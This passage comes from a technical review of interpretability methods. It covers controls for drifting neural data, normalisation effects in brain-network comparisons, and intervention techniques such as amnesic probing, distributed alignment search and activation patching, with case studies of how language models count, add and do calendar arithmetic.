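independent trials. If a and b are both 0.95, a session of 174 trials is worth about 9, but the standard test sets its threshold as if there were 174. Doubling the session makes this 18 against 348, so the error is as large as before. For firing rates that wander without limit, longer sessions make it worse.

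Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein therefore compared each neuron's fit in its own session with its fits to values from other sessions. Those values drift in the same way but can't have influenced the neuron. In one set of basal ganglia recordings, the share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. The comparison doesn't help if a neuron follows a different variable that is correlated with value. The standard test also misclassified 38% of simulated neurons that encoded the probability of choosing an action.

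Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalyzing their own recordings. Using the same comparison and three others, they still found significant numbers of action-value neurons in several brain areas, including parts of the striatum. They also argued that comparing sessions can be too strict. The better side switched about every 40 trials in all their sessions, so values from one session were correlated with values from another, and a real action-value neuron could fit both.

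The same error could occur with activations from a language model. Topic and position change gradually through a document, so 10,000 successive tokens from a few documents provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent observations. The equivalent control would fit the activations to the variable's values from other documents.

### When normalisation decides the winner

Several studies had reported that untrained networks resemble V1, the first visual area of the cortex, at least as closely as trained ones. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, 2026) traced one such result, from Leutenegger's earlier work, to the choice of how to centre and scale the data, which researchers must make before comparing two networks.

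The method measures how much the brain's responses to each pair of images differ, does the same for the network, and correlates the two lists of differences. The difference between two responses is 1 minus their correlation, and that correlation depends heavily on whether the average response is subtracted first (centring). Suppose three points in the brain respond to an average image with 10, 20 and 30. One image changes this by (1, −2, 1) and another by (−1, 2, −1). The measured responses are then (11, 18, 31) and (9, 22, 29), and their correlation is 0.94. After the average response is subtracted, their correlation is −1.

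On the first set of brain scans, Leutenegger tried 28 combinations of normalisation and distance measure. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 and clearly behind in 9, with no clear difference in the other 14. On a second set, with eight people, none of the 28 favoured it under the standard normalisation. When Leutenegger left the shared average response in, one combination favoured it by 0.116, and did so for all eight people. The shared response makes the comparison depend mostly on how strongly each image activates V1 overall, and removing that effect turned the lead into a deficit of 0.009.

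Leutenegger recommends centring the responses within each scanning session and reporting how the ranking changes under other choices. In a regression from the networks' activations to the brain responses, the trained network ranked higher on both sets of scans. But in the same regression, a baseline built only from the images' brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than either network.

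## How do changed inputs and edited activations test a formula?

A second fit can show that a high score isn't evidence of computation, but finding out what an activation responds to, or whether later layers use it, takes an intervention. Changing the input tests the first, which the parcel example called dependence, and editing the activation tests the second. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) summarizes a requirement from earlier work by Ravfogel and others that a good intervention should change one intended factor, leave the rest as intact as possible, and come with a prediction of which way the behaviour should move. A formula allows a stricter test because it also predicts how far the behaviour should move.

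### Changing one variable at a time

In the counting example, where each of the k items takes three tokens, the formulas 0.1t and 0.3k + 0.2 and their average all give the same value on every ordinary prompt. Adding filler changes the position t but not the count k. Replacing one item with three filler tokens lowers k by one and keeps t the same.

| Prompt | k | t | 0.1t | 0.3k + 0.2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
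| Four items | 4 | 14 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Six filler tokens added | 4 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| One item replaced with filler | 3 | 14 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.25 |

The researcher records the activation on each prompt and sees which column it matches.

To test more than a few prompts, the researcher can combine every chosen count with every chosen position. For example, counts of 2, 4 and 6 and positions of 20, 26 and 32 give nine kinds of prompt, each with t − 3k − 2 filler tokens. Count and position are now uncorrelated, so a regression on both can estimate a separate coefficient for each. If the activation is 0.1t, the count formula's R² falls from 1 on the ordinary prompts to −7 on these.

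A crossed design rules out only the alternatives that the researcher has thought of, and crossing two variables, such as item count and position, can tie them to a third. At a fixed position, more items means less filler, so an activation that seems to fall with the count may instead be rising with the amount of filler. Using items of different lengths would separate count from filler, but item length could then also explain the result.

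In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) applied the same logic to a network's outputs. The inputs to a small transformer included numbers a, b, c and d that satisfied (a ∘₁ b) ∘₂ c = d, and the network had to predict the two hidden operators, each drawn from a set of seven that included XOR and OR. Gray took 200 examples with XOR first and OR second. Replacing c and d with values that fit a different second operator should change only the second answer, and the network predicted the new operator 77–100% of the time, depending on the operator. Replacing a and b should change only the first answer, and the second stayed the same 94–100% of the time. Together, the two results make it unlikely that the changed inputs simply disturbed both answers by being unfamiliar.

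Ordinary sentences are harder to edit than lists of numbers because changing one property of a sentence usually changes others. This is one reason researchers often edit activations instead, although those edits test something different.

### Removing the quantity

The simplest edit deletes the quantity and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this with the directions that linear probes find. If a probe reads a property from the activation h with the weights w, the edited activation is

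h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)·w.

Now w·h′ = 0, so that probe can no longer detect the property. Another direction may still encode it, so they train a new probe, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer.

Deleting anything from an activation may harm the network's performance. As a control, Elazar and colleagues delete the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage as deleting the directions that encode the property, the experiment gives no evidence that the network uses the property.

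They tested the last layer of BERT, which predicted words with about 94% accuracy before any edit. (The words were visible in the input, so this is an easy task.) All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
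| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes found phrase boundaries easily, but deleting information about them did not hurt BERT's predictions. BERT may have used that information in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, deleting information about phrase endings lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%, so phrase endings may have a small effect in that setting. Deleting part-of-speech information hurt predictions far more than deleting random directions did.

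The last row is much less informative. Deleting any 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves almost nothing. The deletion also removed more than the grammatical relation. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its final step, accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every other property but only to 73.8% for the grammatical relation.

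Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase boundaries show that a property can be easy to read and still unimportant at that layer.

Deleting an activation also means replacing it with some value. In the counting example, where the formula is 0.3k + 0.2, an activation of 0 would correspond to a prompt with minus two thirds of an item. To avoid such values, van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, used either the average activation over many inputs or activations from altered inputs. They wanted to find which parts of a transformer are needed to write particular operators in an equation. For the logarithm, they found a set of 50 components using averages and 84 using altered inputs, with both sets judged by accuracy. The choice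 of replacement therefore affects which parts of a network seem necessary.

### Swapping it between runs

An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base input, and replaces an activation with the value the network produced there on another input, the source input. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method formally. The method compares the network N with a hypothesised algorithm A, which has a named variable V where the network has an activation H.

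Write N(b; H ← H(s)) for the network's output on base b after H has taken its value from source s, and A(b; V ← V(s)) for the algorithm's output after the same change to V. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two agree. For n inputs it is

IIA = (1/n²) · Σ_b Σ_s [N(b; H ← H(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s))],

where the square bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't.

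Geiger and colleagues give a small example. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two activations are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. The hypothesis is that h₁ holds the first input. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first input across should turn the base into (1, 1) and the answer into "true". But the source has h₁ = 0.60 and the base has h₂ = 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network still answers "false".

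This is the only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source that fails, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94%, even though the hypothesis is wrong. An IIA means little without a baseline. Here, only four of the 16 swaps should change the answer, so swaps that had no effect would score 12/16, or 75%.

### Learning which directions to swap

The network in this example does keep its inputs apart, but not in separate neurons. The combination y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals x₁ exactly, apart from rounding, and swapping y₁ gives an IIA of 100%. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such combinations automatically. It rotates the activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them and rotates back:

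h_new = R⁻¹[(I − D)·R·h_base + D·R·h_source].

Here R is the rotation, I is the identity matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest. Training adjusts R to minimise

Σ_b Σ_s Loss(network's output after the swap, algorithm's output after the swap),

while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap, although a later version called Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. The result of such a swap mixes parts of two activations, and the network might never produce that mixture by itself, which is one way an intervention can mislead.

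Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. They hypothesized that the network first works out whether each pair matches. On the swaps used to train the rotation, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60. A flexible enough search might succeed on a network that computes nothing useful, so they also ran DAS on random networks, where guessing gives 50%. DAS couldn't raise the IIA for small networks, but it could once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

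A hypothesis can reach a perfect IIA and still misidentify the variable that an activation holds. In a second experiment, BERT read two sentences that differed in one word, and the hypothesised variable was whether one word implied the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS found a part of the activation with an IIA of 1.00 for this variable. But Geiger and colleagues split that part into two smaller ones that held the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The activation held the words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The original swap couldn't reveal this because it replaced both words together, which also replaced the relation. In the network that compared pairs, trying to split the match into separate objects in the same way did no better than chance.

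### Two neurons that followed a count

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used these methods on networks that had to count. Each network read a list of 1 to 20 items, then produced the same number of response tokens, followed by an end token. One hypothesis was that the network keeps a single count, which goes up by one with each item and down by one with each response.

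In an LSTM with 20 neurons, the activations of neurons 12 and 18 closely followed this count. Someone fitting formulas to single neurons would probably have stopped there. But when Grant and colleagues swapped both neurons' activations between sequences, the IIA was only 0.399, and the mistakes showed no consistent pattern, such as always being off by one. They then learned a single direction across the network's whole state and swapped the value along it. The IIA rose to 0.826, even though this replaced one number instead of two.

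The comparison favours the learned direction, since it was trained to do well on such swaps, whereas the researchers picked the neurons for their visible correlation. The test is still demanding, because a swap counts as correct only if the network gets every later token right. Raising the remaining count from five to nine, for example, must produce exactly nine more responses. Many of the 20 neurons contributed to the count, and changing two of them left the others at the old value.

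For this network, Grant and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a more flexible linear map. In another kind of recurrent network, that map gave an IIA above 95% both for the single count and for an algorithm that counts items and responses separately. The single count is the difference between the two separate counts, and the map could apparently translate between the two algorithms. A high IIA therefore didn't show which algorithm the network followed.

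Transformers with two layers solved the task differently. Grant and colleagues replaced the entire first-layer activation at one token with that from another sequence. In 96% of trials, the network behaved as it would have without the swap. So it wasn't storing a running count there for later steps to use, and a formula for the count at that point would have described a quantity the network didn't use. Instead, these networks seem to add up the earlier tokens again at every step.

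To test that idea, Grant and colleagues used DAS to swap the amount that each token adds to or subtracts from the total. The IIA was 0.800 for transformers trained on plain lists and 0.935 for transformers trained on lists in which each token had a 20% chance of being filler. They infer that the transformers trained on plain lists partly relied on position. With this much filler, the number of items still has a correlation of about 0.97 with the position where the list ends. But only 11% of ten-item lists contain no filler, so a network that answered from position would usually be wrong. The result compares two groups of networks, but adding filler to the inputs of those trained on plain lists would have tested their reliance on position more directly.

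### Setting an activation to chosen values

Neither deletion nor swapping uses the fitted formula's values. Suppose an activation equals k², where k is the number of items in the prompt, and the rest of the network takes its square root and outputs k. A researcher who fits a line to the activation on prompts with four, five and six items gets 10k − 24.33, with an R² of 0.997.

Replacing the activation with its average makes the network answer 5.07 every time, which shows that the output depends on it. Swapping activations between prompts works perfectly. For example, copying the value 36 from a prompt with six items makes the network answer 6. Swapping would work just as well if the activation held k³, or any other function that gives each count its own value. The error appears only when the researcher writes the formula's own values into the network.

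| Count the researcher wants | Value from the formula | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.67 | 5.07 |
| 8 | 55.67 | 7.46 |
| 12 | 95.67 | 9.78 |

So, of the three kinds of edit, only setting the activation to graded values tests the formula's shape. Changing the input to a longer list would also reveal the curve, since the activation on a prompt with eight items is 64. But the input test alone can't show whether later layers use the activation as the formula implies.

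Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran a graded test on a recurrent network with 192 activations that they had trained to predict the motion of two colliding discs. A fitted formula took the discs' current state and a requested change in one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity, and returned an edit combining four fixed activation patterns. They applied the edit once and let the network predict the next 12 steps without further input. They then compared the prediction with the exact path from a physics simulator given the same change in velocity.

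The velocity edits passed their criteria, which included comparisons with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. They also worked for changes to both components of a disc's velocity, although Liu and Chen had fitted the formula only to changes in one. Position edits failed the controls. The effects of velocity edits soon spread to the rest of the network's state, so although the four patterns are a place to intervene, they don't fully explain how the network represents motion.

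### A helix patched back into a language model

The periodic patterns in number embeddings left open whether language models use them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested this by fitting a formula to the residual stream and writing its values back into the model. For a whole number a, the formula is

helix(a) = C·[a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

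The square bracket holds nine functions of a: the number itself, and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, found by linear regression, turns them into a full activation. With only one period, the points would form an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the first three periods based on the spectrum of the activations, and added 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

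They studied GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, on additions of numbers from 0 to 99. They ran it on a prompt with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with helix(a), and measured how much the model's score for the correct answer a + b rose. (Engels and colleagues had patched fitted values into models in the same way in their calendar experiments.) For comparison, they patched in the true activation, its first nine principal components, the same formula without the linear term ("circles"), and a polynomial with nine powers of a. They repeated this on five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise at any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise from the true activation. (For a mod 2, even the true activation raised the score only slightly, so small differences look large there.)

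| Task | Helix | Circles | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, patching in the helix worked better than patching in the principal components, even though the components came from the true activation and the helix values came only from the formula. The polynomial, with as many terms, achieved only 37%, so the shape of the formula matters. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the numbers in shuffled order, patching it in had no such effect, which shows that nine functions can't fit just anything. Fitting on some numbers and testing on others made no meaningful difference. Deleting the helix directions did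 about as much harm as deleting the whole activation.

This is much stronger evidence than a spike in a spectrum, but the support is weaker for some parts of the formula and some tasks. Circles alone did nearly as well as the helix, so the experiment gives little evidence about the linear term. For multiplication by 1.5, the principal components did clearly better than the helix, so GPT-J must use something there that the helix leaves out. The experiment measured how much one answer's score rose. A stricter test would advance only the parts with periods 2, 5 and 10 by one step and check whether the answer's last digit goes up by one.

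Kantamneni and Tegmark also propose an algorithm in which attention carries the helices for a and b to the last token, middle layers combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers turn that into an answer. As evidence, they fitted formulas of the same kind to the inputs of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and fixed all other neurons at their averages. When the formulas' values replaced the true inputs to those neurons, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the true inputs. They suspect that the model combines the helices through identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a·cos b − sin a·sin b, but they couldn't isolate that step. Their edits therefore give stronger support to the formula for how GPT-J represents numbers than to the one for how it adds them.

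### Combining the results

Tests on inputs and activations together distinguish four cases:

| After changing the named variable alone | After editing the activation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The activation stays the same | The output may or may not change | Wrong variable |
| The activation changes as predicted | The output stays the same | Right variable, unused at this point |
| The activation changes, but not as predicted | Swaps work, but the formula's values give the wrong output | Right variable, used, but wrong formula |
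| The activation changes as predicted | The formula's values move the output by the predicted amount | Right variable, used as the formula implies |

Real results are often harder to place in such a table. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared probes and deletions in models trained on both text and images, including Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. They took the difference between a model's average activations for text and for images as a direction, and deleted it while the model answered text-only questions. Some questions were about whether a described route returns to its starting point. Others, which served as a control, were about the value of a logical expression.

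| Measurement | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, understanding pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the full activation: route or logic? | 100% | At least 99.9% |
| Probe on the full activation: does the route end ahead or behind? (guessing: 67%) | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Probe on the single direction: route or logic? | 100% | 72.9% |
| Extra damage to route questions after deletion | 33.2 points | −7.3 points, not significant |

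The full activations were about equally readable, but deletion selectively harmed route questions only in Chameleon. The first row is weak evidence because the two kinds of question use different words. The second row avoids this problem by comparing route questions only with one another. The probes alone could not have predicted the result in the last row.

However, the deletions in the two models weren't fully comparable. The direction that Zhang and colleagues deleted was easier to read in Chameleon, and they deleted all of it there but only 30% of it in BAGEL, though deleting 50% in BAGEL had no significant selective effect either. They also didn't delete the directions that the endpoint probe had found, so BAGEL may still use the endpoint. Deleting 16 directions from BAGEL's understanding pathway lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and by 32.3 on the controls, which suggests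 that spatial information there shares directions with many other kinds of information. Deleting a direction from BAGEL's image-generating pathway did cause selective damage of 16.8 points.

The direction edited in Chameleon matters, since none of 101 random directions had as large an effect. But the 27.6-point fall in accuracy can't come only from the model losing an ability to follow routes. Route questions have only two possible answers, and Chameleon got 41% to 47% right before the edit, depending on the run, which is about as good as guessing or worse. The edit may have changed how the model words its answers.

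A third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, showed the opposite mismatch. A probe on the corresponding direction distinguished route questions from logic questions only 54% of the time, while probes on random directions averaged 82.5%. A researcher relying on the probe would have passed over that direction, but deleting it from the first nine layers lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 81.3% to 52.7% and left accuracy on a logic task almost unchanged.

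## Does Llama use its circle of months to answer calendar questions?

Word co-occurrences alone can arrange the months in a circle, and a model could use that circle to answer a question such as "What month is six months after August?" by adding angles. If January is at 30°, February at 60°, and so on to December at 360°, then August is at 240°. Moving six months ahead adds 180°, which gives 420°. That is a full turn plus 60°, so the answer is February. A model that worked this way wouldn't need a separate step for passing December, because angles repeat every 360°.

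Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The sine and cosine of the month fit the model's activations well, but someone who inferred the algorithm from that fit would get it wrong.

### The evidence for rotation

Engels and colleagues gave two language models 144 prompts of the form "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B completed 143 correctly and Mistral 7B completed 125, but both failed at the same kind of arithmetic written in symbols, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

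They then edited the activation at the month's token. They used regression on its top five principal components to find the plane that best matched the cosine and sine of the month's angle on the circle. They moved the activation to a different month's point in that plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the one for the new month almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation did. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle of weekdays, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

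The model produces its answer at the prompt's final token, where the top principal components showed no circle. But when Engels and colleagues subtracted the parts of the activations that the starting day and the number of days each predicted separately, what was left in layer 25 of Mistral formed a clear circle of answers. They suggested that the late layers might be using the "clock" algorithm, which places numbers on circles and combines their angles. Earlier researchers had found it in small transformers trained only on modular arithmetic.

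The edits are good evidence that the models use the circle at the month's token, but they can't show how the models then compute the answer. Suppose an edit changes August to March in a question about six months later. Rotation gives 90° + 180° = 270° and addition gives 3 + 6 = 9, both of which mean September. Both algorithms depend on the starting month and give the same answer when it changes.

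### Trouble after December

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the month that comes one to 24 months after each month. They also tested weekdays, times on a 24-hour clock, and ordinary additions such as 6+8=. With January as 1, the accuracy on months depended on the sum:

| Month number plus months added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 | 100% |
| 13 to 24 | 68.1% |
| 25 to 36 | 30.8% |

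A circle has no first month, so four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. The drop suggests that the model treats January as a starting point and has trouble converting larger sums. It also did poorly when Feucht and colleagues explicitly asked it for remainders, using the same range of sums.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence by themselves, because they depend on how the question is asked. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) gave the same model the 144 prompts from the earlier study and counted only the twelve month names as possible answers. It got 95% right, so it must have correctly answered at least 91% of the questions that pass December. On the same combinations of month and interval, Feucht and colleagues' wording gives only 67%. In their tests, the model's overall accuracy for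 intervals of up to a year fell from about 81% to 51% and 19% with two other wordings, about birthdays and due dates.

### Where the model combines month and interval

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a block of neurons called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token separately. Replacing whole activations showed that the number of months reaches the final token by about layer 15 of 32, and the starting month by about layer 18.

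Feucht and colleagues then used distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to swap between runs, at the final token. Copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, should produce December. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on either side of the MLP in layer 18:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Amount added, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
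|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, the IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 points. This MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs into something that determines the answer, and it does so at the same place in all four tasks. (In ordinary addition, the two numbers are already hard to separate beforehand.)

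The high IIA for the answer doesn't show whether the activation holds an angle or a sum. Copying the activation into another month question would produce February whether it held February's angle or the sum 14.

Feucht and colleagues also looked for a circle of answers at the final token, and didn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25. Swaps can already change the answer at layer 18, so the circle appears too late to be how the model combines its inputs. However, they searched only the top five principal components, and Engels and colleagues found their circle of answers only after subtracting the effects of the inputs. Those effects might also have hidden a circle at layer 18.

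### Copying sums between tasks

The strongest evidence comes from swaps between different tasks. Feucht and colleagues ran Llama on a month question and copied part of the layer 18 activation into a run on an addition problem. They copied the part along the directions that distributed alignment search had found for the answers to the two tasks. If the model has computed 8 + 6 for "six months after August", the addition prompt should now produce 14, whatever numbers it contains.

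Two questions with the same answer show why this distinguishes the hypotheses. One month after August is September, and so is thirteen months after August:

| Question | Sum | Angle on the month circle | Remainders for 2, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month after August | 9 | 270° | 1, 4, 9 |
| Thirteen months after August | 21 | 270° | 1, 1, 1 |
| Six months after August | 14 | 60° | 0, 4, 4 |

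Copying the layer 18 activation from each of the first two questions into an addition prompt tends to produce 9 in one case and 21 in the other. If the activation held only a position on the month circle, it would be the same for both questions and copying it would have the same effect. It therefore keeps a distinction that is irrelevant to the calendar answer and that a twelve-month circle can't represent. The swap also probably doesn't carry over the month and the interval separately for later layers to add, since they are much harder to swap individually after the MLP.

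The swap produced the expected number in over 60% of cases, and never produced the name of a month. This figure includes an error in which the model answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit here because calendar sums are small. The error also makes sense if the model stores the sum as a set of waves with periods such as 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. These periods all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every wave. If the model used a circle with a period of 12, it would instead confuse 14 with 2 or 26.

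The swap often worked even for month questions that the model answered incorrectly. To find the month twenty months after October, for example, the model should get a sum of 30 and convert it to June. In 63% of swaps from questions it had answered incorrectly, the addition prompt produced the correct sum. Many of the model's mistakes must therefore happen after the addition, when it converts the sum to a month.

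Feucht and colleagues tested that conversion with swaps in the other direction. When they copied the activation for 6+8= into an unrelated month question, the model tended to answer February. An addition prompt has no starting month to rotate, so the later layers can evidently produce a month from a plain sum. On month questions, these swaps worked about as often as the unedited model answers correctly. The success rate was at least 40% across the three calendar and clock tasks, which leaves many failures unexplained.

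The weekday results fit the hypothesis less well. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday activations into additions, the resulting numbers were consistently four too high, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1. They used this numbering for the reverse swaps too. But when they edited the waves directly, numbering Saturday as 0 and Monday as 2 worked best. They chose both numberings after seeing the results, so the weekday experiments are weaker tests of the hypothesis. They suggest that weekdays, unlike months, have no standard numbering for the model to learn.

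### Writing a new sum into the model

Kantamneni and Tegmark had found that GPT-J represents numbers with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama's activations for addition problems to look for similar waves representing the sum. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Using the same probes, they also found circles with these periods in the activations for month questions, which the probes had not been trained on.

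Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from the interpretability company behind the project, explains how such waves can add numbers. Each period gives a smaller problem, in which only the remainder matters. For six months after August:

| Period | Six | August | Sum, as a remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

These three remainders show only that the sum ends in 4. The model also needs a longer period, such as 20 or 50, to distinguish 14 from 4, which would mean April.

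To test whether the model uses the waves, Feucht and colleagues changed them while it answered calendar questions. Four months after March normally gives 7, or July. If the waves are set to the values for 6, the model should answer June. For a target sum n′, they set each pair of wave coordinates to

α·r·(cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T)),

where T is the period, r is the pair's original distance from the centre and α is a strength that they chose. For months they changed the waves with periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and for weekdays only those with periods 2, 5 and 10. On average, the most likely answer moved to the intended month, weekday or hour.

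This is impressive for probes trained only on addition, since they can't have learned anything specific to calendars. But the edits needed a strength of 10, which makes each circle ten times its natural size. In a footnote, Goodfire calls the resulting story "compelling, but incomplete". Results also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. The edits worked for most targets on the question about seven months after January, but largely failed on the one about three months after January. Feucht and colleagues conclude that these waves at layer 18 don't fully override what later layers do.

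The month targets also ran only from 1 to 12, so the edits tested whether a sum of 6 produces June but not whether a sum of 14 produces February. The evidence for this wraparound comes from the swaps.

### The 28 neurons that do the adding

Each neuron in this MLP uses two sets of input weights to compute two numbers, then adds its output vector to the residual stream, scaled by their product. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose output vectors lay largely in the directions that hold the answer to an addition. They chose the cutoff by eye, and 28 neurons passed it, about 0.2% of the layer. They repeated the search for each of the other tasks and found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28.

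They then set the activations of these neurons, or of all the others in the MLP, to zero. The results below are for intervals of up to one full cycle:

| Task | No edit | Only the 28 active | The 28 set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

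On questions about months, silencing more than 99% of the layer's neurons lowers accuracy by less than four points, whereas silencing these 28 lowers it by over 44. Even without these 28, accuracy stays well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute.

The neurons fall into groups whose responses to the sum repeat with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and each group writes to the wave with the same period. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons respond mainly to the starting time through one set of input weights and mainly to the interval through the other. Each of these neurons combines the two numbers by multiplying them. For each period, the group's outputs add up to a vector that points to roughly the correct remainder.

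Only some of these periods count against the month circle. Any pattern that depends only on the answer month repeats every twelve steps, so its waves can have periods of 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 or 2. Two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Silencing them shifts probability towards neighbouring months, which have the wrong parity. This shows that the model uses parity, but that is consistent with both hypotheses, because adding or subtracting 12 doesn't change whether a number is odd. Neurons with periods of 5 and 10 are much more informative, because their waves have different values at 9 and 21, even though both sums give the same month.

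### Do the two papers conflict?

At the August token, August has a position on the circle of months, and the model uses that position to determine the starting month. At the final token, layer 18 adds 8 and 6. By layers 22 to 25, the answer also has a position on a circle.

Most of what Engels and colleagues observed fits this account. They edited the month's own token in early layers, where the edits should work whichever algorithm the model uses afterwards. Their circle of answers was in layer 25 of Mistral, about as deep as the one Feucht and colleagues found in Llama. Engels and colleagues also suggested that late layers compute the answer by combining angles on the calendar circle. This doesn't fit, but they offered it as a possibility and their experiments didn't test it.

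Haim and McNamee's edits also support a division by token position and layer depth. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, changing the starting month at its own token affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the predicted month at the final token affected it mainly in the last third. Haim and McNamee made these edits by adding the difference between two months' average activations, so their result doesn't depend on fitting a circle.

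The late circle affects the output too. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve through Llama-3.1-8B's average activation for each answer at layer 28, near the end of the model. Moving an activation along the curve took the model's prediction through the months in order, while moving it in a straight line often made the prediction jump between distant months. But layer 28 comes long after the addition, so a circle can control which month the model names without having been used to calculate it.

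The circle may play a different role at the start. Gupta and colleagues repeated the weekday version of this experiment but edited the weekday's own token at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each weekday, then changed quickly between one day and the next. This would be expected if later layers only need to identify the day before converting it to a number. In that case, the model uses the circle to tell the days apart but can't move around it by any amount it likes.

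The papers also studied different models. Engels and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, while Feucht and colleagues used only Llama-3.1-8B and caution that other models may work differently. No experiment described here rules out a clock algorithm in Mistral.

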